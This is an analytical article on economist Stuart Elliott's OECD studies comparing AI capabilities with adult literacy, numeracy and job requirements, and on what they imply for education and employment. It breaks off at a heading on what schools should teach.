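# Stuart Elliott on AI Capabilities and the Future of Education

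## Elliott's career and early studies of computers and jobs

Stuart W. Elliott is an economist who compares what computers can do with what people do at work. He is a senior analyst at the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries that also runs international tests of students and adults. Since 2007 he has argued that computers are approaching the skills most workers use, and that schools and governments need to know this decades ahead because today's pupils will still be working then.

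Elliott's claim concerns skills more than the number of jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, Elliott (2018) recalled that farming once employed roughly 80% of the workforce and now employs a few percent, and he could easily imagine a similar shift out of today's occupations. The harder question is what skills people would need in the jobs that remained. Elliott now manages an OECD project, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, whose staff are trying to identify which human capabilities will remain too difficult for AI and robots over the next few decades, and what education would let most people acquire them.

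### From educational testing to AI

Elliott studied economics at Columbia University and earned a doctorate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He also had postdoctoral training in cognitive psychology at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the OECD's *Stuart W. Elliott* page. Before moving to the OECD, he worked at the US National Academies, private nonprofit institutions that Congress chartered to advise on science and policy. There he directed the National Research Council's Board on Testing and Assessment and led studies on educational tests, occupational certification, information technology and productivity measurement.

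One of those studies, the National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011), bears directly on how much schools can be expected to achieve. It examined whether students learn more when rewards or penalties depend on test scores. Elliott directed the work and edited the report with the sociologist Michael Hout, who led the committee. The committee reviewed 15 incentive programs, including the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which penalized schools for poor results, and the exit exams that many states require for a high school diploma. Teachers under pressure can drill the material on the test, so scores may rise faster than learning. The committee therefore looked mainly at results on separate tests that carried no consequences.

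The gains were small. Incentives aimed at whole schools produced some of the larger ones, about 0.08 standard deviations, mostly in elementary school mathematics. Exit exams lowered the graduation rate by about 2 percentage points and did not raise achievement. In *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, an article on the study in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Hout, Elliott and the writer Sara Frueh explained that a gain of 0.08 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. Matching the highest-performing countries would require a move to the 84th, and they knew of no intervention that had produced one. In his work on computers, Elliott has argued for large improvements in what people can do, knowing how little one favored reform had delivered.

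### Two scales for comparing people with computers

Any such comparison needs a common yardstick, and Elliott has used two. His early studies relied on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which rates the level of each ability that an occupation requires on a seven-point scale. Sample tasks, known as anchors, give the numbers a meaning, usually at levels 2, 4 and 6. These come from O*NET's *Level Scale Anchors*:

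| Ability | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | Understand signs on the highway | Understand an apartment lease | Understand an instruction book on repairing AI systems |
| Oral comprehension | Understand a television commercial | Understand a coach's instructions for a sport | Understand a lecture on advanced physics |
| Oral expression | Order at a restaurant drive-thru | Give instructions to a lost motorist | Explain advanced genetics to college freshmen |

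(An older O*NET edition had missile guidance systems where the table has AI systems.) Trained job analysts assign the ability ratings. Workers supply most of O*NET's other information, but some people find abilities hard to understand, as the psychologist Suzanne Tsacoumis explained at a 2007 workshop. The proceedings are in the National Academies' *Promising New Data and Research Methods*.

Elliott's later work, from 2017 onwards, uses PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests working-age adults in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. PIAAC places people and questions on the same 500-point scale. A person's score marks the difficulty at which that person has a 67% chance of answering correctly. Someone who scores 300 in literacy has a 95% chance with a question of difficulty 250, but only a 28% chance at 350. The scale divides into proficiency levels, which the OECD's *Reporting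 the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* illustrates with test questions:

| Level | Points | A literacy question at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Under 176 | Find in a bank's text message how long a code stays valid |
| 1 | 176–225 | Find the number of bicycle bases in a city, from a short brochure |
| 2 | 226–275 | Find out how to order a recycling cart, on a six-page website |
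| 3 | 276–325 | Decide which advantages in an advertisement for online training fit one employee's account of a course |
| 4 | 326–375 | Pick a statement on which a blogger and a study director quoted in an article would agree |
| 5 | 376 and above | None in the 2023 survey |

An adult in the middle of a level gets about two-thirds of its questions right, and an adult at the bottom gets about half right. The numeracy levels have the same point ranges. At Level 2, adults can carry out multi-step calculations and read a stacked bar chart, and at Level 5 they can judge whether a data set supports a claim. Level 4 is the middle of the O*NET scale but close to the top of PIAAC's, so the two systems' level numbers are not equivalent.

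### The 2007 pilot

Elliott presented his first projection, "Projecting the Impact of Computers on Work in 2030", at the 2007 workshop. He picked a date more than twenty years off because he thought schools would need at least a decade to make any major change, and he didn't want the need for one to go unnoticed "until it is too late".

Elliott started from the 52 abilities in O*NET and set aside 30 on which, in his view, computers already outperformed people. He sorted the rest into language, reasoning, vision and movement. He then searched the journal *Artificial Intelligence* for descriptions of current research detailed enough to place on the O*NET scale. One project aimed at customer service for sales and repairs. Another produced verbal descriptions of cars moving in a traffic video. Elliott assumed that engineers would develop such ideas over the next decade and that employers would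 adopt them widely in the decade after. On that basis, he expected computers in 2030 to reach level 4 in language, 5 in reasoning, 3 in vision and 3 in movement.

The last step was to hold those four numbers against what each occupation requires:

| | Language | Reasoning | Vision | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, projected for 2030 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| K-12 teachers | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
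| Top executives | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The abilities Elliott projected for computers equal or exceed the teachers' requirements in every column, so he counted most teaching jobs as ones computers could do. Executives need more language and vision ability than he projected for computers, so he expected no major effect on executives' jobs.

Elliott repeated the comparison across the economy and estimated that 60% of US employment was in occupations whose abilities computers could replace. The figure was 93% in sales, 90% in office and administrative support, 88% in food preparation and serving, and 74% in education, training and library work, but 10% among health care practitioners and 6% in legal occupations. Sales, office and food work together account for more than half of the 60%.

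The method is sensitive to single ratings. For example, the language level required of teachers equals the level projected for computers. If Elliott had read the same articles and rated computers at 3 for language, teachers would have dropped out of the total.

He told the workshop that the exercise was rough and that he was asking for help with a method. "You are not supposed to believe any of this," he said. He also rejected the idea that 60% of workers would be out of a job. His analysis removed one part of the distribution of skills, he said, and employment would then cluster in the other parts. An occupation in the affected range might disappear or become more demanding, and there could still be teachers in 2030 with higher abilities than today's. But Cech (2007), in *Job Skills of the Future in Researchers' Crystal Ball*, reported Elliott's view that most workers would stay ahead of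 computers only with "unprecedented investments in education for both children and adults" by the following decade. The original paper was gloomier about the long run. In the coming decades, people without the necessary skills could become "essentially unemployable", according to a summary by SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows science and technology policy.

### Objections at the workshop

Kenneth Spenner, a sociologist at Duke University, gave the formal response. He called the paper fascinating and its assumptions "absolutely heroic". Nobody had checked whether the articles Elliott selected represented the state of AI research, and Spenner proposed that a group of AI experts review the selection. Elliott alone had rated the research on the O*NET scale, at levels 4, 5, 3 and 3. Spenner wanted professional job analysts to score the articles as though they were scoring an occupation. He also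 asked whether O*NET's abilities were the right thing to measure, since the database also rates skills and knowledge. Finally, he questioned the assumption that computing power would keep growing exponentially, because memory, power demands or heat might limit that growth.

His other doubts went to the economics, and they seem to me the more damaging kind: no improvement in the ratings would remove them.

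In the pilot, employers adopt technology "swiftly, smoothly, and efficiently", whereas railroads, electricity and flexible manufacturing spread unevenly and with many setbacks. Technology in the pilot also affects jobs only by destroying them. Spenner gave the example of the telephone. Thirty years earlier, the method would have correctly predicted that digital switching would eliminate operators but missed the call centers and telemarketing firms that the same switches made possible. He still thought the approach had "great promise" and was worth improving.

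The labor economist David Autor made a related argument that people might keep working alongside superior machines, because two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Elliott answered that in the short run companies would keep hiring people for whatever they still did better. He did not think the trade model applied to an end state in which computers did every task better and the economy could run without human labor. Autor replied that farming and manufacturing were already heavily automated and the country had full employment.

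The figure for teachers drew the most attention at the session. Helen Ladd, an economist at Duke, called it "a little absurd" and asked who would program the computers, since teachers' work differs from classroom to classroom. The moderator, Christopher Sager, doubted that a computer could replace work that depends on a personal relationship. Elliott pointed to Eliza, a simple scripted program from 1966 that many people had responded to with strong emotion. But he conceded that his pilot covered only cognitive abilities, and that teachers also have a social and emotional role.

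### The 2014 essay

Elliott returned to the problem in *Anticipating a Luddite Revival*, a 2014 essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. This time he sampled articles published from 2003 to 2012 in *AI Magazine* and *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*. He found 15 articles on systems with language capabilities, 21 on reasoning, 22 on vision and 17 on movement. Many of the systems combined several of these capabilities. To guard against enthusiasm, he looked specifically for each system's limits.

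The language systems could typically handle the equivalent of a few pages of text, much less than a lecture or a book. Some reasoning systems performed at an expert level on narrow problems, such as dating geological landforms. The articles from the first five years described no systems with common sense. In the later five, some systems, including one that played the quiz show *Jeopardy*, drew on the Web to reason about a broad range of subjects. Robots collected trash on public streets and fetched drinks and laundry in an apartment.

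Elliott judged these systems roughly comparable to the level 4 anchors in all four areas. He then grouped the O*NET abilities into two clusters, one for language and reasoning and one for vision and movement, and gave each occupation its highest rating on any ability in each cluster. About 81% of US jobs needed nothing above level 4 in either cluster. Part of the difference between this figure and the 60% from 2007 probably comes from vision and movement, which Elliott had projected at level 3 in the pilot and now placed at level 4.

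The essay met some of Spenner's objections. The sample of research was wider and covered a defined period, though Elliott still chose it himself, and the two language projects he had cited in 2007 seem to reappear in it. He no longer needed to forecast computing power, because he relied on systems that researchers had already demonstrated. His position changed most on adoption. He wrote at length about diffusion lags, the time between a demonstration in research and wide use at work, and noted that even electronic invoicing can take decades to spread. He dated the change only to "the next few decades".

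Other objections still applied. Elliott was again the only rater, and he used O*NET's abilities but not its skills or knowledge. He did now describe how employment might shift, with health care, education, science, engineering and law expanding to absorb people from the other 80% of jobs, but he doubted that most of the labor force could move into such demanding work. He considered only existing occupations and again left out jobs that nobody has thought of yet, which Spenner had illustrated with call centers. Elliott also called for regular reviews of computer capabilities, an idea he later pursued at the OECD.

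### The projections against late 2026

The nearest current equivalent of the pilot's capability ratings is *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper of May 2026. Its authors compare current AI with the requirements of occupations in nine domains, including social interaction, which the pilot left out. They express the result as a gap, where zero means that AI already matches what the job requires. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reported the gaps for the main occupational groups, shown here beside Elliott's percentages from 2007:

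| Occupational group | Jobs computers could do by 2030, projected in 2007 | Gap between AI and job requirements, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 90% | 0.8 |
| Production | 53% | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 88% | 2.5 |
| Sales | 93% | 2.6 |
| Education | 74% | 5.8 |
| Legal | 6% | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 36% | 6.4 |

The pilot's projections of capability have held up well for office work, where the gap has nearly closed four years early, and reasonably well for sales and food service. They were clearly wrong for education, most likely because a purely cognitive comparison leaves out much of what teachers do, as Elliott conceded in 2007. The new measure is not an independent test, since it is based on the OECD AI Capability Indicators, whose development Elliott leads. Those indicators first appeared in June 2025, and AI has advanced quickly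 since, so the measure is more likely to overstate the gaps than understate them.

The OECD says its measure does not predict job loss. In November 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4.0% and 163.6 million people had jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Employment has shifted partly in the direction Elliott expected. Office and administrative support fell from 17% of employment in 2004 to 11.4% in May 2025, and sales fell from 11% to 8.6%, while food preparation and serving rose from 8% to 8.8%. The 2004 figures are rounded ones from Elliott's paper, and the 2025 figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*. These shares do not separate the effect of AI from that of online shopping or older office software.

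Government forecasters also do not expect a collapse in employment soon after 2030. In *Occupations with the largest job declines*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035, while the number of cashiers will fall by 6.5% and the number of general office clerks by 6.0%. Office and administrative support as a whole is projected to lose 4% of its jobs, or 752,100 (Fortune, 2026). The Bureau also expects 926,700 new jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, partly because of demand for AI systems and related consulting. Spenner's two economic objections, slow adoption and new work, have so far held up better than the pilot's assumption that employers would widely use a capability within twenty years of its appearance in research.

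## The evidence that AI is reaching adult literacy and numeracy

To place a research system on the O*NET scale, Elliott had to decide whether software that handled a few pages of text could, for example, understand an apartment lease. O*NET does not supply a lease or a task that would show whether a reader had understood it. A test question comes with a text, a task and a correct answer, so a computer scientist can judge whether a machine would answer correctly without guessing what the task involves.

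PIAAC also let Elliott compare computers with people directly, because about 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies took it in its first cycle, between 2011 and 2018. Experts can rate the same questions again a few years later to see how much AI has improved.

### The 2016 assessment

Elliott (2017), in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, reported the first attempt. Eleven computer scientists, who worked on language, reasoning, common sense, vision and machine learning, each judged whether computers could solve the PIAAC questions in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. They answered yes, maybe or no for each question, then discussed their answers as a group. They did not run any system on the test. Spenner had criticized the 2007 pilot because Elliott alone rated the technology, and using a panel of eleven largely addressed that objection.

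The experts considered only techniques that researchers had already demonstrated, though no finished product had to exist. They could allow for up to about a year's work by several people and $1 million to adapt a technique to PIAAC. In his 2018 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Elliott compared this allowance to what a large company might spend to automate reading tasks that its staff perform often.

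Elliott used two literacy questions to explain what the experts found easy and hard for computers. In a Level 3 question, people read a web page about international phone calls and work out when to dial a particular calling code. In a Level 4 question, they look through search results for books on genetically modified food and pick the book that criticizes the arguments on both sides.

A computer could come close to answering the phone question by searching the page for the code given in the question. The book question has no keyword that leads to the right book, so a computer would have to understand the question and each description. The experts thought this was still too hard for the techniques of 2016. The book question was also too hard for most people, since only 12% of US adults scored at Level 4 or 5.

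The experts' average ratings put computers at about Level 2 in literacy. The result stayed the same when Elliott left out the answers that experts were unsure of, the questions they disagreed on and the experts with the most extreme views. Because only a few of the eleven experts might know about a new technique, he also estimated an upper bound by counting a question as solvable if at least three of them thought it was. By that measure, computers came close to Level 3. Forecasts for 2026 by three of the experts gave a similar result. The experts also put computers at about Level 2 in numeracy and problem solving.

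Elliott then combined the ratings with PIAAC's data on how people use these skills at work. He estimated that 62% of workers in OECD countries used the skills every day at a level that computers were "close to reproducing". Another 25% did not use them daily, and only 13% used them daily at a level clearly above that of computers.

The 13% seems to depend on the upper bound. According to figures the OECD published later, 70% of workers use literacy every day, with 32% below Level 3 in proficiency, 27% at Level 3 and 11% at Level 4 or 5. If computers were only at Level 2, about 38% of workers would use literacy daily at a higher level. The words "close to" therefore matter, but Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, omitted them in his foreword, where he wrote that two-thirds of workers used the skills at a level "on a par with that of computers".

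### The 2021 follow-up

Elliott's team at the OECD repeated the exercise for literacy and numeracy in 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mila Staneva drafted the resulting study, the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). Six of its eleven original experts had also taken part in 2016. The experts rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions online, on a five-point scale from 0% (AI cannot do it) to 100% (AI can). They then saw how the group had voted and discussed the results for four hours.

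The team counted a question as solvable if most of the experts with a definite opinion thought AI could answer it. On that rule AI could solve 80% of the literacy test, up 25 percentage points from 2016:

| Difficulty of literacy question | AI, rated in 2016 | AI, rated in 2021 | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 68% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
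| Levels 4 and 5 | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Whole test | 55% | 80% | 50% |

In 2016 the experts in effect judged that AI could read about as well as the average adult. By 2021 they thought it was well ahead, especially on the hardest questions, although there are only 12 of those. An adult at Level 3 would get 67% of the whole test right and an adult at Level 4 would get 86%, so a score of 80% falls between them. About 90% of adults in OECD countries are at Level 3 or below.

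The team credited the improvement to large language models, such as GPT, that developers train once on a huge body of text and then adapt to particular tasks. A change in the panel could also have raised the score, but the score from the six experts who took part both times rose even more, from 48% to 85%. But the team described the rise in the experts' average ratings as significant at p = 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and with so few raters, the size of the rise is less certain than its direction.

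### Why the experts split on numeracy

As a group, the experts judged that AI could answer about two-thirds of the numeracy questions, but few of them individually held that view. Five gave AI an average rating of 20% or less, and four gave it 80% or more. At least two-thirds of those with a definite opinion agreed on only 18 of the 56 questions.

The experts disagreed mainly about what kind of system to imagine. In one question, people use a traveling salesperson's logbook to work out what the company owes for the last trip, which is the miles driven times a rate, plus a fixed daily amount. Some experts reasoned that engineers could train a program on enough similar tables, and rated AI highly. Others asked whether a single system could handle this table and also every graph, map and photograph in the test, and rated it low. The same disagreement had come up in literacy, but it mattered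 less because most literacy questions consist of text.

Pictures were a particular problem for AI. The experts gave it its lowest rating on a PIAAC numeracy question that asks people to count the bottles in a photograph, which most adults find easy. Computers can count easily too, but packaging hides many of the bottles, so the question tests AI's vision more than its numeracy.

None of the eleven changed their ratings after the discussion. In September 2022 the team therefore brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI, gave them a fuller description of PIAAC with nine sample questions, and told them to imagine a single system taking the whole test. Their group ratings were close to those of the first eleven, 12 points lower on Level 2 questions and somewhat higher at the other levels. The four also disagreed with each other, but about timing. The rules allowed up to a year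 to adapt existing techniques, and the field was moving so quickly that three of the four thought a year would probably be enough. The most negative specialist rated AI as it stood that day, but he also expected it to pass within a year.

AI's numeracy score fell by 14 points between 2016 and 2021. The team considered a real decline implausible and concluded that AI's numeracy had probably changed little. One expert, Vasile Rus, cut his average rating from 70% to 2% because he now had a more general system in mind. But when the team counted only the six experts who served both times, AI's scores rose at every level of difficulty, including from 54% to 93% on Level 3 questions.

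The scoring rule matters as much as the panel. A 14-point drop in numeracy to 66% implies a score of about 80% in 2016, above the 74% expected of an adult at Level 3. Elliott placed computers at Level 2 in 2017 using the same ratings, because he averaged them instead of taking a majority vote. If experts split six to five in favor of AI, a majority vote counts the question as a full success, while an average counts it as roughly half of one. The numeracy figures from both years are therefore weak evidence of what AI could do. The literacy figures are stronger evidence because 78% of the experts with a definite opinion agreed on a typical question, compared with 62% in numeracy.

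### Objections to the method

An obvious weakness of both studies is that they report opinions about what AI systems could do. Elliott acknowledged this in 2018, but replied that the experts were prominent researchers who knew the literature, and that going through the questions individually let them explain what made the harder ones difficult. The OECD team added that direct tests of AI mostly cover topics researchers are working on and leave out many skills people use at work. That was a good reason to ask experts in 2016, when no single program could attempt the whole of PIAAC, but it is weaker now that general-purpose models can take the test.

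The OECD has given such models questions from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds, which allows a rough check on the experts. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* summarizes a separate exercise in which experts were 61% confident that AI would solve PISA science questions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, solved 66% of the science questions and 73% of the reading questions, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*. Confidence is not the same as a success rate, but the experts do not seem to have been far off.

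In mathematics, by contrast, the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* found that AI scored below students. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 35% of a set of PISA tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 answered 40% in March 2023, while students averaged 51%. The experts had judged that AI could answer two-thirds of the questions on the PIAAC numeracy test, on which the average adult gets 57%. The tests differ, and the experts could assume a year of adapting the AI systems. Still, the PISA results suggest that the skeptics on the numeracy panel were more accurate about general systems of that time.

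The OECD has reported these numbers inconsistently. In *ChatGPT and PISA*, Schleicher said scores rose from 28% to 46% in mathematics and from 65% to 85% in science. That is an 18-point gain in mathematics, compared with 5 points in the other account. He dated the lower scores to March 2022, which must be wrong because ChatGPT came out eight months later.

It is also unclear how well a test score predicts ability at work. Engineers can build a system that does well on a test but fails on slightly different tasks, a problem called overfitting. The experts in the follow-up generally agreed that systems trained on enough similar questions could solve most of the literacy test one question at a time, and that such systems would have no practical use. The OECD team answered that overfitting affects every test of AI. The team had tried to limit the problem by giving the later experts more information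 on the skills behind the questions, and it warned readers not to assume that AI could handle everyday reading as flexibly as an adult with the same score. Overfitting worries me less now than it would have in 2021, since developers built today's general models for a far wider range of tasks than PIAAC covers.

Even a perfect score would cover only some of the skills used in most jobs. The team counted how many workers use literacy every day together with other skills, such as writing, persuading, organizing and physical work. About 36% combine it with at least five of these skills, and fewer than 1% use literacy without any of them. The team accepted that measuring the effect on employment would require assessing all the skills people use at work.

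### The forecast for 2026

In 2021 most of the eleven experts predicted that AI would be able to answer every literacy and numeracy question in PIAAC by 2026. The four specialists predicted the same for numeracy. The three experts who had made forecasts in 2016 were more cautious, and expected AI to solve 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions by 2026.

Nobody appears to have published a current model's results on the PIAAC questions, so the evidence is indirect, but for literacy it is strong. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension Question Difficulty* (2025) found that language models clearly outscored human participants on standardized reading questions. The humans got between 82% and 90% right, depending on the subskill. Models have improved a great deal since then. The forecast for literacy has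 very probably come true, at least for text-only questions.

The mathematics in adult numeracy tests is no longer an obstacle for AI. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) noted in *Humanity's First Exam* that AI has helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. PIAAC's hardest questions require only everyday statistics and geometry. The remaining doubt is how well AI can interpret images, which some comparisons of AI with people leave out. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), for example, draws on 64 released PISA questions with known human success rates but excludes every question that required visual material.

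Kelly and colleagues at Google tested for this kind of weakness. They wrote 544 prompts that people find easy and gave them to 18 models. One task is to count the coffee mugs without steam in the foreground of a picture, much like counting the bottles in PIAAC. Models from several companies got it wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text.

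Another benchmark of visual reasoning supports the same conclusion. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models and attributed 53% to misperceiving the image, 41% to wrong inferences about things the image did not show, and only 5% to faulty logic.

These errors are now uncommon in the best models. The top five models in Humanity's First Exam answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Those prompts were chosen partly because a failure would be surprising, so ordinary questions probably produce fewer errors. An adult at Level 4 would get about 90% of the PIAAC numeracy test right. The best current models would very likely beat that, and so would outscore the great majority of adults on both the literacy and numeracy tests. The experts predicted that AI would answer every question correctly, which is less certain because the models might still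 fail on a few pictures.

PIAAC would also not detect inconsistency, because people take the test only once. That weakness matters more at work than one or two lost points. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average for the top five models fell to 85.8%. An employer who wants software to read thousands of delivery notes or meter photographs needs that kind of consistency.

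## Whether education can keep most people ahead of AI

When Elliott's experts first rated the PIAAC questions in 2016, they thought most of the hardest ones were still beyond computers. In principle, workers could stay ahead by learning to read at Levels 4 and 5. In his 2018 essay, Elliott argued that most of them probably could not, and that this might be what sets AI apart from earlier technologies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

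1. Most workers use literacy every day at work. In the United States, three-quarters do.
2. AI is close to the level of literacy that most of these workers have.
3. Employers will automate many of their reading tasks over the next few decades, using techniques that already exist.
4. Education cannot lift most adults to Levels 4 and 5 in that time.
5. Other major work skills may turn out like literacy, with most people no better than the machine.

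Elliott concluded that if other skills turn out like literacy, the remaining jobs will be much harder, and displaced workers may be unable to learn them. If most people keep a clear lead over computers in some other skills, he expected an adjustment much like past ones, at least for a few decades.

AI is now more capable than Elliott's argument requires. The best models probably outscore most adults on PIAAC, so even a worker who reached Level 4 might not be ahead of them. The limits of education still matter, because literacy is a foundation for reasoning and problem solving. Elliott found it hard to imagine people doing serious critical or creative work if they could not answer a question like the one about books on genetically modified food.

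### How far education can raise literacy

Elliott used PIAAC's first results to estimate what education could achieve. These are the shares of adults at Levels 4 and 5 in literacy:

| Country | All adults | Adults with postsecondary education |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12% | 24% |
| Finland | 22% | 36% |
| Japan | 23% | 37% |

More schooling and better schooling both seem to help. But if the United States sent everyone to college and taught them as well as Japan does, more than 60% of adults would still fall short of Level 4. The share would probably be even higher, since the people who go to college now tend to be stronger readers already.

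Elliott also pointed out that adult literacy had been falling. In its 2023 report, his OECD team compared PIAAC with a similar survey from the 1990s in 19 countries and economies. The share of workers at Levels 4 and 5 had dropped by three percentage points, to 13%. Aging populations and increased immigration weaken this as evidence against schools, because both lower average scores and offset the gains from longer schooling. But tests of 15-year-olds, which aging doesn't affect, also show little progress. Of 23 countries that took every PISA reading test from 2000 to 2018, only Germany, Poland and Portugal improved significantly, and six declined.

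Finland is the best evidence that Elliott was too pessimistic. He treated 36%, the share of Finns with postsecondary education who scored at Levels 4 and 5 in literacy, as near the limit of what large education systems know how to achieve. In 2023, 35% of all Finnish adults scored at those levels, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

The OECD changed parts of the survey between the two rounds and advises some caution in comparing them. At least one change made Finland's later result look worse, since the 2023 figure includes people who could not complete the interview because of a language barrier, and the earlier figure left them out.

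Finland's average literacy score rose by 15 points while Japan's fell by 6, according to the OECD's *Insights and Interpretations* (2024). Most countries did not see a rise like Finland's. The OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* shows that the average for 25- to 64-year-olds fell by 9 points across countries with data from both rounds. The fall was 19 points among people who had not finished upper secondary school, 12 among those who had, and 9 among those with a tertiary qualification. Every group's score fell by at least as much as the overall average, which is possible because more adults now have degrees.

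In most countries, the top 10% of adults improved and the bottom 10% declined, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024).

The average OECD adult is also far below Level 4, scoring 260 points when the level starts at 326. Adults with a tertiary qualification average 283, and even in Finland they average 314. The 66-point gap for the average adult is about 1.2 standard deviations. Hout, Elliott and Frueh knew of no intervention that had achieved a smaller gain, from the 50th to the 84th percentile. If a country at the OECD average improved as fast as Finland has over the past decade, its average adult would reach Level 4 in a little over forty years. Elliott's claim therefore holds for the next few decades, but he set too low a limit on what education can achieve.

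### AI tutors

AI itself might speed up learning. The OECD (2026) concluded in its Digital Education Outlook that generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use. Without such principles, students who hand tasks to AI do better on the tasks but don't learn more.

Even good teaching would have to produce large gains to change Elliott's conclusion. If AI tutors raised every adult's literacy by a quarter of a standard deviation, the share of adults at Levels 4 and 5 in the average OECD country would rise from 12% to about 17%, assuming scores follow a bell curve. That gain would be about three times the effect of the school-wide test incentives that Elliott studied, and the average adult would need almost five gains of that size to reach Level 4.

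### Social and physical skills

People would not need to read better than computers if most of them were better at something else, and forecasters often suggest social skills. Elliott thought these forecasters were overestimating people and underestimating computers. Computers can already do the social tasks that most people can do, such as recognizing a face or responding to a direct request. Many people cannot conduct a sensitive negotiation or win the trust of an angry customer, which were tasks that computers could not do in 2018.

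The important measure is how many people outperform the computer, because the best performers alone cannot fill a labor market. Suppose a computer negotiates better than 90% of people. The other 10% might still make a good living at it, but "learn to negotiate" would be poor advice for everyone else. On the PIAAC literacy scale, a computer at Level 1 threatens few workers because few adults read that badly, while a computer at Level 3 threatens most of them because few read better.

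Elliott said that nobody had yet compared people and computers carefully enough to know how they compare on social skills. The OECD's 2026 exposure measure partly answers this, because it rates AI well below what jobs in teaching and social services require. But it compares AI with jobs, and Elliott was also asking about people, so we can't use it to estimate how many former office clerks could become social workers.

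Physical skills also matter, and they can reverse the implication for schools. Elliott discussed them in his talk "Education for Future Jobs" at the Computing Research Association's *Summit on Technology and Jobs* in Washington in December 2017. He sorted jobs by the cognitive and physical skill they require, much as he had in 2014, when he rated about four-fifths of US jobs at a medium level or below on both.

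In one scenario, computers take over cognitive work up to the medium level but robots make little progress. Employers would still need people for the physical parts of those jobs. For example, an AI system might diagnose a fault while a repair technician does only the handwork. Such workers would need less education than today.

In the other scenario, robots take over the physical work as well. Few medium-level jobs would remain, and most people would need much more education to qualify for the more demanding ones. A government that tracked only the progress of language models could not tell which scenario to prepare for.

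The model is simple and starts from today's mix of jobs. But the number of highly skilled jobs could grow, and employers could create jobs that need a different combination of skills.

### Whether displaced workers will find new work

Many economists expect education to keep most people ahead of AI. They point out that automation has brought more jobs and higher living standards over two centuries. According to Reason's *Are Robots Going to Steal Our Jobs?*, David Autor, who had questioned Elliott at the 2007 workshop, said in a lecture that "every time is different" and called repeated predictions of human obsolescence arrogant. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors noted in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* that such worries often appear when growth is weak, as in the Great Depression.

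Elliott's OECD team described how the recovery might work. AI lowers the cost of production, prices fall, customers buy more, and companies hire more people. AI also creates new tasks, such as producing data and checking its output. US job openings that asked for AI skills rose from about 20,000 in 2012 to almost 150,000 in 2018, which is still very few in an economy with more than 160 million jobs.

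Elliott accepts that new work can replace old work, as it did when people left farming, but he argues that economists have not shown that displaced workers could do the new jobs. In the nineteenth century, machines replaced craftwork with more standardized tasks, which are easier to train people for. Optimists about AI usually describe future jobs that call for critical thinking, creativity and initiative, and then add that education must improve. An economy could run on either kind of job, but filling the jobs that optimists describe would require an improvement in education that most countries have not managed.

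This is a good reply to an argument from history alone, but it is less effective against Autor's point that people can gain from trade with machines that are better at everything. Elliott wrote that a work-based economy requires most people to be able to develop better skills than computers have. That seems too strict, because people could keep jobs that a machine would do better, as long as its owner had more valuable uses for it. Their wages might be low, however, and this argument gets weaker as computing gets cheaper.

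The Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz had described a race between education and technology, in which inequality grows when schools fail to keep up with employers' demand for skill. In *Rethinking the Race Between Education & Technology*, published in the same issue of the magazine as Elliott's essay, Phillip Brown and Ewart Keep (2018) questioned whether employers would go on demanding more skill.

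Employers may choose to use technology to simplify jobs. Brown and co-authors had called this "digital Taylorism", after the system that turned craft knowledge into assembly-line work. A company records what its skilled staff know, puts it into software, and either automates the work or gives it to a few less-skilled people. A small group of "developers" keep the freedom to think for themselves. "Demonstrators", who can include teachers, nurses and managers, carry out procedures that others designed. "Drones" in call centers and data entry follow a script. More education would then mostly increase competition for the developer jobs.

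Brown and Keep presented this as one of three possible futures, alongside a shortage of skilled workers and an end to most paid work. They did not think technology alone would determine which one came about. Germany's government, for example, proposed stronger collective bargaining so that employees would have a say in how companies introduce digital tools.

If Brown and Keep are right about simplified jobs, Elliott's pessimistic conclusion does not necessarily follow, because displaced workers could learn the jobs that remain. But they also warned that better voice recognition and AI could eliminate scripted work, so the simplest jobs may not last. They were no more hopeful than Elliott about education systems, noting that many young people leave school without basic math or a good command of their native language, that some countries concentrate their funding for learning on childhood and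 early adulthood, and that many US and British employers were cutting back on training.

### What schools should teach
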